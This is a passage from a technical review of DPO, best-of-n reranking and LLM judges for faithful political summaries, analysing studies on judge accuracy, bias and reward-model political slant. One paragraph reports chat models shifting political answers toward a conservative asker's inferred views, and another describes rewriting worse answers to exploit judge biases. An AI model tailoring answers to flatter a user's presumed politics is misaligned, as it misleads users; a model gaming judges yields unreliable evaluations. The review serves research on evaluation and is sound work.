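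Razin and colleagues then trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per request, and a judge ranked refusals above compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was aimed only at refusal.

Pairs of summaries may carry a similar risk. A model's summaries of the same article often make mostly the same points, and a faithful one may differ from an unfaithful one in a single claim. DPO won't necessarily fail on summaries in most cases, as Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. But a falling loss is not evidence that faithful summaries have become more likely, so a developer has to track the chosen texts' log-probabilities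 and check fresh samples.

### Remedies for displacement

One remedy is to remove the most similar pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitation of the chosen text also raised refusal rates, but by less.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes a training method that keeps them. In its comparison, plain DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.4%. The rate was 4.3% with the imitation term and 4.6% with Cal-DPO, another remedy for displacement. A method can therefore counteract displacement and still produce worse answers than plain DPO. One of the two papers tested refusals and the other tested general answer quality, so the choice between filtering and keeping difficult pairs probably depends on the task.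 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a separate method, ComPO, for pairs in which the model barely separates the two texts.

Other remedies change the penalty. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker goal, whose penalty applies only to texts in the training pairs. The best solution to that goal cuts every training text to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability if some text outside the pairs has at least as high a reward. That condition nearly always holds because the data contain only two texts per request.

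Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one. If a chosen text's log-probability falls by 2 nats, its β rises from 0.1 to 0.74, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with each method, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the untrained model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
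| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen texts that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each later pass, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO is clearly more stable here, but its win rate of 51% is barely an improvement on the untrained model. Chosen texts still lost some probability with SquaredPO, and Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Developers using plain DPO can get some of the same protection by stopping after one pass.

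*ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that handle both images and text. It reports that under standard DPO, the implied reward of the chosen responses rose, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. If the implied reward is the usual log-ratio, a positive value means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, which is a milder problem than the one Razin and colleagues defined.

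### Making pairs from a ranking

Pairing the best of nine scored candidates with the worst gives one pair, with the widest difference in score. Pairing every higher-scored text with every lower-scored one gives up to 36 pairs. If the judge uses a five-point scale, the maximum is 32, because at least four pairs must have tied scores. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier and used all six pairs from each set.

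Zhai and colleagues use an intermediate method, pairing the best candidate with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. This gives four pairs from nine candidates and leaves out the middle one. The pairs include both large and small differences in quality. A developer can also form pairs without a ranking, by contrasting the outputs of two decoding methods.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, sampled 128 responses per request and paired the best with the worst for DPO training. On all three sets of requests, a separate reward model scored the resulting model well above one trained on pairs of two random samples. Choosing the winner with the hybrid of best-of-n and MBR raised the score further. But the comparison with two samples doesn't show how much of the gain came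 from the pairing rule, because the larger pool also contains better responses.

The lowest-scoring sample may not be the best choice for the rejected text. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that the rejected text should score about two standard deviations below the mean. Its method uses the highest-scoring of all n samples as the chosen text and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected text. A larger n therefore improves the chosen text without making the rejected text more extreme. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the method only roughly matches the finding.

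*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) analyses this trade-off for reward models that learn from such pairs. A larger n widens the difference between chosen and rejected texts, which makes each comparison easier to learn from. It also reduces connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link different texts. For example, pairs that contain only excellent and terrible summaries give little direct information about how to order two fairly good ones.

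Pairs also become out of date. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of texts from the reference model, but the model's typical mistakes change as it learns. In the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises a text's probability if the text truly wins its comparisons more often than the model implies, and a text absent from the data provides no signal. A new kind of mistake missing from the old pairs can therefore go uncorrected.

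Developers address this by training in rounds. In each round, they sample from the current model, have the judge score the new texts, and train on pairs made from them. Zhai and colleagues did this at every training step, with the original model as the judge. They tested the method on Reddit summaries using TinyLlama, a model of about one billion parameters. A reward model gave their method an average score of 2.97, against 2.24 for DPO on a fixed human dataset and 2.78 for RLHF. Overlap with human-written summaries was almost the same as for DPO (0.275 against 0.273), so the gain appears only in the reward model's score. Their method also uses a different loss from DPO, so the fresh samples may not account for all of the gain.

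### Wrongly ordered pairs

If the judge ranks an unfaithful summary above a faithful one, the resulting pair trains the model towards unfaithfulness. DPO's weighting makes this worse as training proceeds. If the model has learned to separate faithful from unfaithful summaries by 20 nats, with β = 0.1, a correctly ordered pair has a weight of only 0.12 because the model already favours the faithful summary. A wrongly ordered pair has a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as large.

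If a quarter of the pairs are wrong and the model can't distinguish them from the correct ones, the opposing effects of the two groups balance when the implied probability is 0.75, a gap of about 11 nats. Random errors in a minority of pairs limit how strong a preference the model learns but don't reverse it. A large model that sees the same pairs several times may instead memorise the wrong ones individually.

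A quarter is a realistic noise rate, since Jinnai and colleagues cite it as the usual rate of disagreement in human preference data. They also cite an experiment in which best-of-n, using a judge trained on labels with that much noise, got worse beyond 16 candidates. Label noise thus affects DPO through its training pairs and best-of-n through its judge.

The simplest correction assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being wrong. It replaces the loss with a weighted average:

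(1 − ε) × loss for the order given + ε × loss for the reverse order

Training then moves the model's implied probability towards 1 − ε instead of 1. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it stops widening the gap for a pair at 22 nats. Another version subtracts the second term instead of adding it and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over random labelling errors, this version's loss equals the loss on correctly labelled data, but it can be negative for individual pairs, which may make training less stable.

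Zhai and colleagues' loss has the same form as the weighted average but uses a separate probability for each pair. The judge compares the two texts, and the probability it assigns to each answer becomes the target. A close comparison might have a target of 0.55 and a clear one 0.95. This should help when the judge's confidence reflects its accuracy, but a confident mistake still gets nearly full weight.

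These corrections don't work for systematic errors. A judge that overrates long summaries will repeatedly rank long unfaithful summaries above short faithful ones, and the model will learn to write at length. A constant ε can reduce this effect but can't reverse it, because it weakens what the model learns from correct rankings equally. Iyengar found many wrong mathematics answers that most of the eight judges accepted, which suggests that such shared errors are common, at least in that subject. Some work on factual accuracy uses more targeted fixes, such as masking individual sentences or flipping suspect labels.

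### DPO compared with best-of-n

DPO does its sampling and judging in advance, so it uses less compute than best-of-n once there are enough requests. Suppose a developer samples nine summaries for each of 5,000 articles to make training pairs, which takes 45,000 generations and as many judgements. Best-of-nine needs eight more generations per request than single sampling, so its extra generations reach 45,000 after 5,625 requests. Training also takes compute, so DPO needs more requests than that to come out ahead, but a busy service would soon receive them.

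The original DPO paper compared DPO with best-of-n sampling at n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128. Rafailov and colleagues trained the reward model for best-of-n on the same human preferences as DPO, and GPT-4 judged the results. Best-of-n stopped improving at around 64 to 128 candidates. In single-turn chat, one sample from the DPO model did about as well as the best of 128, or better. On Reddit summaries, DPO's highest win rate against human-written summaries was about 61%, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning and a lower rate than DPO's for best-of-n. The largest model had only 6 billion parameters, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. Jinnai and colleagues cite several later studies in which best-of-n beat trained models, so neither method is better in general.

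Best-of-n has an advantage on new requests because the judge evaluates the actual candidates. A DPO model has to apply what it learned from other requests, and nothing checks the single text it returns. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained DPO model on news articles, its win rate against the reference summaries was 36%, compared with 26% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. DPO therefore carried over better than the alternative they tested, but neither model came close to its Reddit result. The reference summaries also differed between the two datasets, so the drop doesn't measure only lost skill.

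Best-of-nine sampling makes no text more than nine times as likely, but DPO has no such limit. DPO can therefore make a rare kind of summary common, whether it is good or bad. A developer can also combine the methods by training with DPO and then choosing the best of several samples from the trained model.

Replacing the judge is much easier with best-of-n than with DPO. A new judge takes effect on the next request, whereas a DPO model has to be retrained, as Jinnai and colleagues note. The developer can still reuse the old candidates by having the new judge score them and building new pairs from the scores. The new training run should start from the reference model, because the trained model retains what it learned from the old judge's scores. Best-of-n also works with a model that the developer can use only through a paid service and can't train.

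## How well do automatic judges recognise bias and unfaithfulness?

Best-of-n sampling and DPO both depend on a judge that can pick the better of two summaries of the same article. A judge can fail at this even if it separates good summaries from bad ones across a large collection, so the usual measures of its quality can be misleading.

### A test with known scores

Ri and colleagues built a test of 370 article-summary pairs whose exact coverage and faithfulness scores they knew in advance. Five graduate annotators marked the key points of 50 documents, and the researchers used these to assemble summaries with chosen numbers of supported and unsupported points.

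They compared each metric with the correct scores in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise accuracy, which they call "winrate", is how often the metric picks the better of two summaries of the same article.

Of the older metrics in the test, ROUGE-L matches words that appear in the same order in both texts, and BERTScore matches words by meaning. The recall version of each suits coverage, and the precision version suits faithfulness. SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are trained models that estimate whether a source supports a text, while FineSurE checks individual spans. The prompted judge is Mistral-7B, a small open model, which scores on a five-point scale.

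| Quality | Metric | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | BERTScore (recall) | 0.527 | 0.815 |
| Coverage | ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.473 | 0.780 |
| Coverage | Prompted judge | 0.707 | 0.739 |
| Faithfulness | AlignScore | 0.650 | 0.773 |
| Faithfulness | UniEval | 0.629 | 0.768 |
| Faithfulness | MiniCheck | 0.578 | 0.747 |
| Faithfulness | ROUGE-L (precision) | 0.333 | 0.714 |
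| Faithfulness | BERTScore (precision) | 0.366 | 0.655 |
| Faithfulness | Prompted judge | 0.706 | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness | SummaC | −0.016 | 0.315 |
| Faithfulness | FineSurE | 0.084 | 0.216 |

The correlations support Ri and colleagues' conclusion that metrics based on language models are strong evaluators and that traditional metrics underperform. But on pairwise accuracy, which matters more for choosing between candidates, BERTScore beat the prompted judge on coverage, and both word-comparison metrics beat it on faithfulness. AlignScore did well on both measures of faithfulness, and Ri and colleagues used it to evaluate their finished summaries.

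The test may favour metrics that compare wording, because the key points are rewritten excerpts and probably keep some of the articles' vocabulary. The errors it tests for are also cruder than many real ones. A summary that praises a policy the article attacks should be easier to catch than one that slightly overstates the article's claim.

### The judge that chose the summaries

To select summaries, Ri and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, with one prompt for coverage and another for faithfulness. The coverage prompt worked reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.732 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.749. The faithfulness prompt gave these results:

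| Compared with | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True faithfulness | 0.616 | 0.519 |
| True coverage | 0.702 | 0.671 |

The faithfulness judge therefore tracked coverage better than faithfulness, and its pairwise accuracy on faithfulness was close to chance.

Part of the reason is the prompt, which requires the judge to check for missing major arguments and give the top score only to summaries that include all of them. With the faithfulness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), the judge instead rates only how much of the answer is faithful to its context, from none to all.

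The correlation of 0.616 also overstates how well the judge recognises faithfulness. Coverage and faithfulness both have the number of supported points as their numerator, so adding a supported point tends to raise both. Even the scores from the coverage prompt had a correlation of 0.334 with true faithfulness. Selection with these two prompts probably improved mostly coverage, and the small gain in faithfulness that human annotators later found may be a by-product.

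Larger judges were not clearly better at recognising unfaithfulness. Of the seven models that Ri and colleagues tried with the faithfulness prompt, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest correlation (0.735) but a pairwise accuracy of only 0.343. Qwen2.5-32B had the best pairwise accuracy, at 0.590.

A judge that guessed would score 0.5, and ties are the most likely reason some figures are well below that. On a five-point scale, two summaries of the same article often get the same score, and a tie may have counted as a wrong choice. If so, 0.519 understates how useful the Qwen judge is for best-of-n, which breaks ties at random and so would pick the better of two tied summaries half the time.

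### Why correlation and pairwise accuracy diverge

Suppose two judges each score two summaries of two articles:

| Summary | True faithfulness | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 1, first summary | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Article 1, second summary | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Article 2, first summary | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Article 2, second summary | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |

Judge A's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the truth but can't be used to choose between the summaries of either article. Judge B's scores have a correlation of 0.60 and lead to the wrong choice for both articles. Both judges correctly rate the first article's summaries as better than the second's, which raises the correlation but doesn't help to choose between summaries of the same article.

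Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

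GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored 67% of the pairs as ties. Choosing the response it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would give. It found the best of the four responses 32% of the time, against 25% for a random guess. Rescaling the scores of the judges Landesberg tested raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average, but hardly changed which responses they chose.

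The other judges varied widely on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The table measures agreement with reference scores that came with the dataset, which Landesberg did not recompute from people's votes. The task was general chat, not summarising. Still, the table suggests that a strong recent judge can capture most of the available gain.

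Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 67%. Ri and colleagues' test may have the same weakness, since its summaries range from those with a few omissions to those with many false claims. Nine summaries from one model are likely to differ less. In a pilot where all the candidates came from one model, Landesberg's judge had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very uncertain.

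On 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised GPT-5's share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. Where separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect differences between responses it had scored equally. But comparing every pair among four candidates did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that accounted for the cost of the comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also calculates agreement separately for each request before averaging, which avoids rewarding a judge for recognising easy requests.

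### Judges that rerank samples

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters by how much their choices improved a model's responses. For each request, the model wrote one response by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling, and the judge picked one of the ten. A score of 0 means the picks were no better than always taking the greedy response, and 1 means the judge always picked the best of the ten.

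The best judge, Skywork-Critic-70B, scored 0.177, less than a fifth of the possible gain. The best reward model scored 0.113. Four judges, including both versions of Prometheus-2, scored below zero, which means their choices were worse than the greedy response. Random choice scored −0.193.

These results are for mathematics, programming and following instructions. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on general requests, best-of-n with Prometheus-2 did slightly better than greedy decoding, so the kind of request matters.

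A judge's size mattered more for reranking than on RewardBench, a popular test made of fixed pairs of responses. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was only 4% less accurate than the 70-billion version on RewardBench, but it scored 0.039 for reranking, against 0.177 for the larger version. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the two responses in a pair come from different models, so a judge can often get the right answer from clues in style or formatting, which are rarer among samples from one model.

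### Newer tests on faithfulness

Judges that check each text against its source have done better in some recent tests. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tests a judging method called FaithJudge on FaithBench, a set of summaries labelled by people for hallucinations. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 84% with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful texts, so guessing gives 50%. Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement among the annotators, and some of the labels were wrong.

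If the judge were 84% accurate on both faithful and unfaithful text, pass/fail selection could raise a model's rate of faithful outputs from 30% to at most 69%. But FaithJudge flagged fewer hallucinations than the annotators did in summaries by several families of models, and this would lower the maximum.

Accuracy also depends on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the labels on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. If errors were independent, a judge that is wrong on 10% of sentences would get every sentence right in 59% of five-sentence summaries, and a judge that is wrong on 29% would get every sentence right in 18%.

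Judges seem to do worse when comparing two texts. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports results on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether judges pick the better of two answers or summaries based on a given source. Most open models and specialist reward models were only slightly better than chance overall. Many favoured the shorter text, which helped them on conciseness but hurt them on completeness. They also often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal when the source was insufficient, and so would reward the kind of answer most likely to be unfaithful. DPO training on examples of such judgements improved the results in most categories, so the weakness may be partly due to a lack of suitable training.

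Automatic judges can rank different writers more easily than they can rank several samples from one writer. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five language models judged summaries written by people and by the same five models. All five favoured the human summaries on faithfulness and informativeness, as human raters did. This is good evidence that current judges can detect average differences in faithfulness between sources of summaries, but averages over many articles hide mistakes on individual ones.

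### Position, length, style and self-preference

Judges' best-known systematic preferences concern a text's position, length, style and author.

A judge that compares two texts may favour the first or the second because of its position. The usual check is to repeat the comparison with the order reversed and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. Scoring each candidate separately, as Ri and colleagues did, avoids this bias but produces more ties when the scores are coarse.

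Length can have a large effect on judges' decisions. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a language model lengthen the worse answer in pairs from RewardBench. The average length roughly doubled, and error rates rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for a Llama judge and from 34.7% to 65.7% for a Mistral judge. Many judges on ContextualJudgeBench preferred shorter answers, so a developer can't assume that every judge overrates long texts. A judge of coverage should sometimes prefer longer summaries, because they have room for more key points. Ri and colleagues limited the problem by asking for one-sentence summaries.

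A judge biased towards confident style would score "The Left rejects the policy" above "Some on the left doubt the policy", even if the article supports only the second. This bias would be especially harmful when judging political summaries, because dropping a qualification can change what people appear to believe.

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to overrate its own text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excludes each model's scores for its own summaries, and *Play Favorites* proposes a statistical method for measuring the bias. Self-preference affects ordinary best-of-n less than comparisons between models, because one model writes all the candidates and their order doesn't change if the judge overrates them all equally. But it can distort the choice if the candidates come from several models, or if the judge favours the samples that most resemble its own writing. Ri and colleagues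 used Llama to write the summaries, Qwen to select them, and Mistral and AlignScore to score them in the automatic evaluation.

### Searching for unknown preferences

Checking for known preferences can't reveal the others. Lai and colleagues designed BiasScope to search for them automatically. It begins with a list of seven known biases and uses a stronger "teacher" model to test a judge:

1. The teacher takes pairs of answers whose correct order is known and rewrites each worse answer to appeal to one of the biases on the list, without correcting it.
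2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices.
3. When the judge picks the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more of what it was rewarding.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names any biases that it finds and merges duplicates.
5. To test each new bias, the teacher adds it to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a separate set of pairs with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.
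6. The process repeats with the longer list, up to four times.

Lai and colleagues ran this on seven open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number fell from 48 for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. The rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and from 41.7% to 52.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The biases they describe include a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for text that exactly matches the source. The second would lead a judge of summaries to reward copying.

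The counts are uncertain because a bias passes step 5 if the error rate rises at all, and with many candidates some will pass by chance.

Lai and colleagues also argue that length doesn't explain the effect, but their evidence is mixed. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised the two judges' error rates by about 20 percentage points. Shortening these answers to roughly their original length reduced that increase to 2.2 points on average. But shortening may also have removed the biased content or left the answers visibly incomplete, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect was due to length.

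Lai and colleagues then built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, by adding ten biases to JudgeBench answers and keeping only items that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders. After human checking, 1,178 items remained. Four of five strong models did no better than chance. GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time, although Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong only 20.4% of the time. The results show that biases found in a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, can also mislead much larger ones. They don't show how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the items were selected for being misleading.

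DPO on ordinary preference data raised a Mistral judge's error rate on RewardBench from 14.3% to 20.6%. When the worse answers in the same data were biased, DPO instead lowered the error rate from 14.3% to 13.3%.

### Political slant in reward models

A judge can also favour one side's political opinions. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 13,855 pairs of short statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. Three open reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

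Human preference data reflect many goals, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a small open model, and four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trained model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The slant usually grew with model size.

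The political preference also varied by topic. For the models trained on truth, left-leaning statements had the clearest advantage on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty. The models were small and are now old, so the experiment's measurements are of historical interest. But it also raised the question of why training on apparently neutral facts would produce a political preference, which still matters to anyone who selects texts with a judge of truthfulness.

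Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the slant. The first was that the truthfulness data contained political content, such as questions about climate change. They found such content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the slant remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements share superficial features, such as negative words. A simple model that used only sequences of up to three words showed a similar slant for the facts written by language models, but not consistently for the other datasets. They did not determine what causes the slant.

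A third possibility is that the preference comes from the base model, which has learned from its training text which opinions tend to accompany which facts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) takes this view of value biases in general. The evidence on base models' politics is mixed. Earlier work that Fulay and colleagues cite found base models more right-leaning than models with further training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), which used GPT-4o-mini to label models' policy recommendations, found that base models' recommendations leaned left, though usually less than those of chat models.

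Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the goals of training lead to a left-leaning slant. He argues that an honest model must accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which the far right more often rejects, and that avoiding harm reflects progressive values. He therefore objects to treating the slant as a defect. The paper is an opinion piece with no new data.

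His argument about honesty could explain a slant on climate policy, but it explains the rest of Fulay and colleagues' results less well. Their models weren't trained to avoid harm, and most of the example statements are about what governments should do, which facts alone can't settle. Scientific consensus also doesn't explain why the same models would favour the left on unions and the right on the death penalty.

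Differences in score may partly reflect how the paired statements were written. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and it may have expressed one side's views more naturally than the other's. When Fulay and colleagues had a small language model classify the statements, it gave left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. They also found right-leaning statements written in a style more typical of the left.

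*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions reward models favour. Later work has also studied chat models, which often serve as prompted judges. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six chat models leaned left on three sets of political questions, but moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most. This doesn't replicate the reward-model result, but it suggests that a prompted judge's slant could change with what the prompt reveals about the user.

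For perspective summaries, the effect of a judge's political slant depends on how the candidates differ. A left-leaning judge may still choose correctly if every candidate reports the same right-leaning argument equally strongly, because it may lower all their scores by the same amount. But if one candidate softens the argument, the judge may score it highest for being closer to the left, even though it misreports the author's view.

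## Do these methods make summaries more faithful to their sources?

Human annotators rated political summaries as slightly more faithful when Ri and colleagues chose the best of nine candidates, and more faithful still after DPO. The summaries improved mainly because they included more of each side's arguments; unsupported claims fell only slightly. Studies of news, dialogue and other texts also report gains, though most rely on automatic scores.

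### The experiment on political perspectives

The articles come from PoliSum, a dataset that pairs left-leaning and right-leaning opinion writing on the same topic. After removing duplicates, Ri and colleagues used 1,716 pairs for training and the other 100 for testing. Each side of a pair contains about five short texts. The model sees both sides but has to summarise only one, in a single sentence that starts with "The Left" or "The Right". It can therefore credit one side with the other's argument, as well as make things up.

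They compared six methods, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model:

- Zero-shot prompting asks for the summary once, with no examples and no checking.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own summary three times.
- Debate runs three copies of the model for three rounds, and each copy revises its summary after reading the others.
- PINE alters the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. It gives more weight to the side that the summary is about and reduces the effect of the order in which the texts appear.
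- Reranking is best-of-n sampling with nine candidates.
- DPO trains the model on its own ranked summaries.

For DPO, they ran the cycle of writing, scoring, pairing and training ten times, so the later pairs came from a partly trained model. Training took two to three days on four data-centre GPUs.

The Qwen judge ranked the summaries for both reranking and DPO. In the automatic evaluation, Mistral scored coverage and AlignScore scored faithfulness. Using different models for selection and evaluation makes it harder for a method to score well just by exploiting one judge's errors. But Mistral and Qwen were given the same coverage prompt, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

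DPO did best on both automatic measures. It raised coverage by 0.59 on the five-point scale and faithfulness by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ri and colleagues describe these as gains of about 12% and 8%, which are percentages of the whole scale, not of the starting score. Reranking came second. The other methods hardly changed coverage and scored lower on faithfulness than zero-shot prompting.

### What the annotators found

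Four political science undergraduates marked the key points in articles and summaries, then checked which points matched. Zero-shot summaries scored 0.347 for coverage and 0.642 for faithfulness. Reranking raised these to 0.410 and 0.673, and DPO to 0.437 and 0.724. Self-Refine and Debate improved coverage a little but left faithfulness about the same, and PINE improved neither.

Even the best method, then, left out more than half of the key points, and more than a quarter of what it did include lacked support. The average numbers of points per summary were:

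| Method | Supported | Omitted | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 1.338 | 3.059 | 0.765 |
| Self-Refine | 1.412 | 2.912 | 0.794 |
| Debate | 1.368 | 2.971 | 0.735 |
| PINE | 1.206 | 3.235 | 0.706 |
| Reranking | 1.544 | 2.882 | 0.735 |
| DPO | 1.721 | 2.500 | 0.618 |

The paper reports 75 ratings per method, but every average in the table is a whole number divided by 68, so the averages were probably calculated from 68 ratings. If so, the annotators found 52 unsupported points in the 68 zero-shot summaries, 50 in the reranked ones and 42 in those from the DPO model.

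These differences are small compared with the variation between summaries. The number of unsupported points per summary had a standard deviation of 0.855 for zero-shot prompting and 0.739 for DPO. If the ratings were independent, the difference of 0.15 between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could easily produce it. DPO's gain in supported points, 0.38 with a standard error of 0.15, is much less likely to be due to chance. Reranking's gain of 0.21, with a standard error of 0.16, is less certain. All the methods summarised the same articles, so comparing them article by article might give more precise results.

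The counts are also slightly inconsistent. If the articles were the same for every method, supported and omitted points should add up to the same total, but the totals range from 287 for DPO to 302 for PINE. This makes DPO's coverage look slightly better than it is.

One printed example concerns left-leaning criticism of President Biden's response to the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. The zero-shot summary covered one of the three passages an annotator had highlighted, and the DPO summary covered all three. But the DPO summary also reports a concern that Biden's leadership style may undermine democratic values, which isn't in the passages printed with it. This concern may come from elsewhere in the articles. If it doesn't, the DPO summary improved coverage but added an unsupported claim.

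### How a judge near chance could raise faithfulness

In Ri and colleagues' own test, the Qwen judge picked the more faithful of two summaries only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Its choices still improved faithfulness, which is surprising, and the point counts may explain how.

Adding a supported point raises a summary's faithfulness score even if every unsupported point stays in. The 68 zero-shot summaries had 91 supported and 52 unsupported points (91/143 = 0.64), while the reranked summaries had 105 and 50 (105/155 = 0.68). Adding the 14 supported points without removing any unsupported ones would have given 105/157 = 0.67. So about four fifths of the gain came from better coverage, which the judge could recognise fairly well.

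The same calculation accounts for a little over half of DPO's gain. The rest came from the ten fewer unsupported points, which may be chance. If the reduction is real, the judge may have been right slightly more often than wrong, which can be enough to improve the model over thousands of pairs. The judge may also be better at comparing real summaries than the artificial ones in the test, but it is just as likely to be worse, because real samples differ less from each other.

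The DPO model may also have improved partly because it was trained on this task, using 1,716 pairs of articles, while the other five methods used a model that was not. That training could have taught it to keep the two sides apart, which even a crude judge might reward.

The comparison can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require training one model on pairs ranked for coverage alone, another on randomly ordered pairs, and a third to imitate the top-ranked summaries. A more direct test of faithfulness would use AlignScore for selection, since it was much better at ordering pairs, and human judges for evaluation.

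It is also unclear how many candidates DPO used. Reranking used nine, but the paper calls three the base setting for DPO in its later comparisons. DPO may therefore have done better than reranking while using a third as many candidates per article in each pass. This is plausible because each training pass starts from a model that has already improved.

### More debate, more revision and a simpler judge

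Debate and Self-Refine might have done worse only because they used less computation, so Ri and colleagues gave both methods more computation and scored the results automatically. The researchers ran Debate with up to nine copies of the model and nine rounds. With nine copies and at least four rounds, Debate scored slightly higher on coverage than DPO with three candidates, but not higher than DPO with 18 candidates. Its faithfulness stayed below DPO's in every setting.

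Self-Refine improved the coverage of summaries but not their faithfulness over up to 18 rounds of revision, and it remained worse than DPO on both. Both methods seem to get the model to add material but not to check it. Self-Refine also relies on the model to judge its own summary, and a model that misread an article the first time may misread it again.

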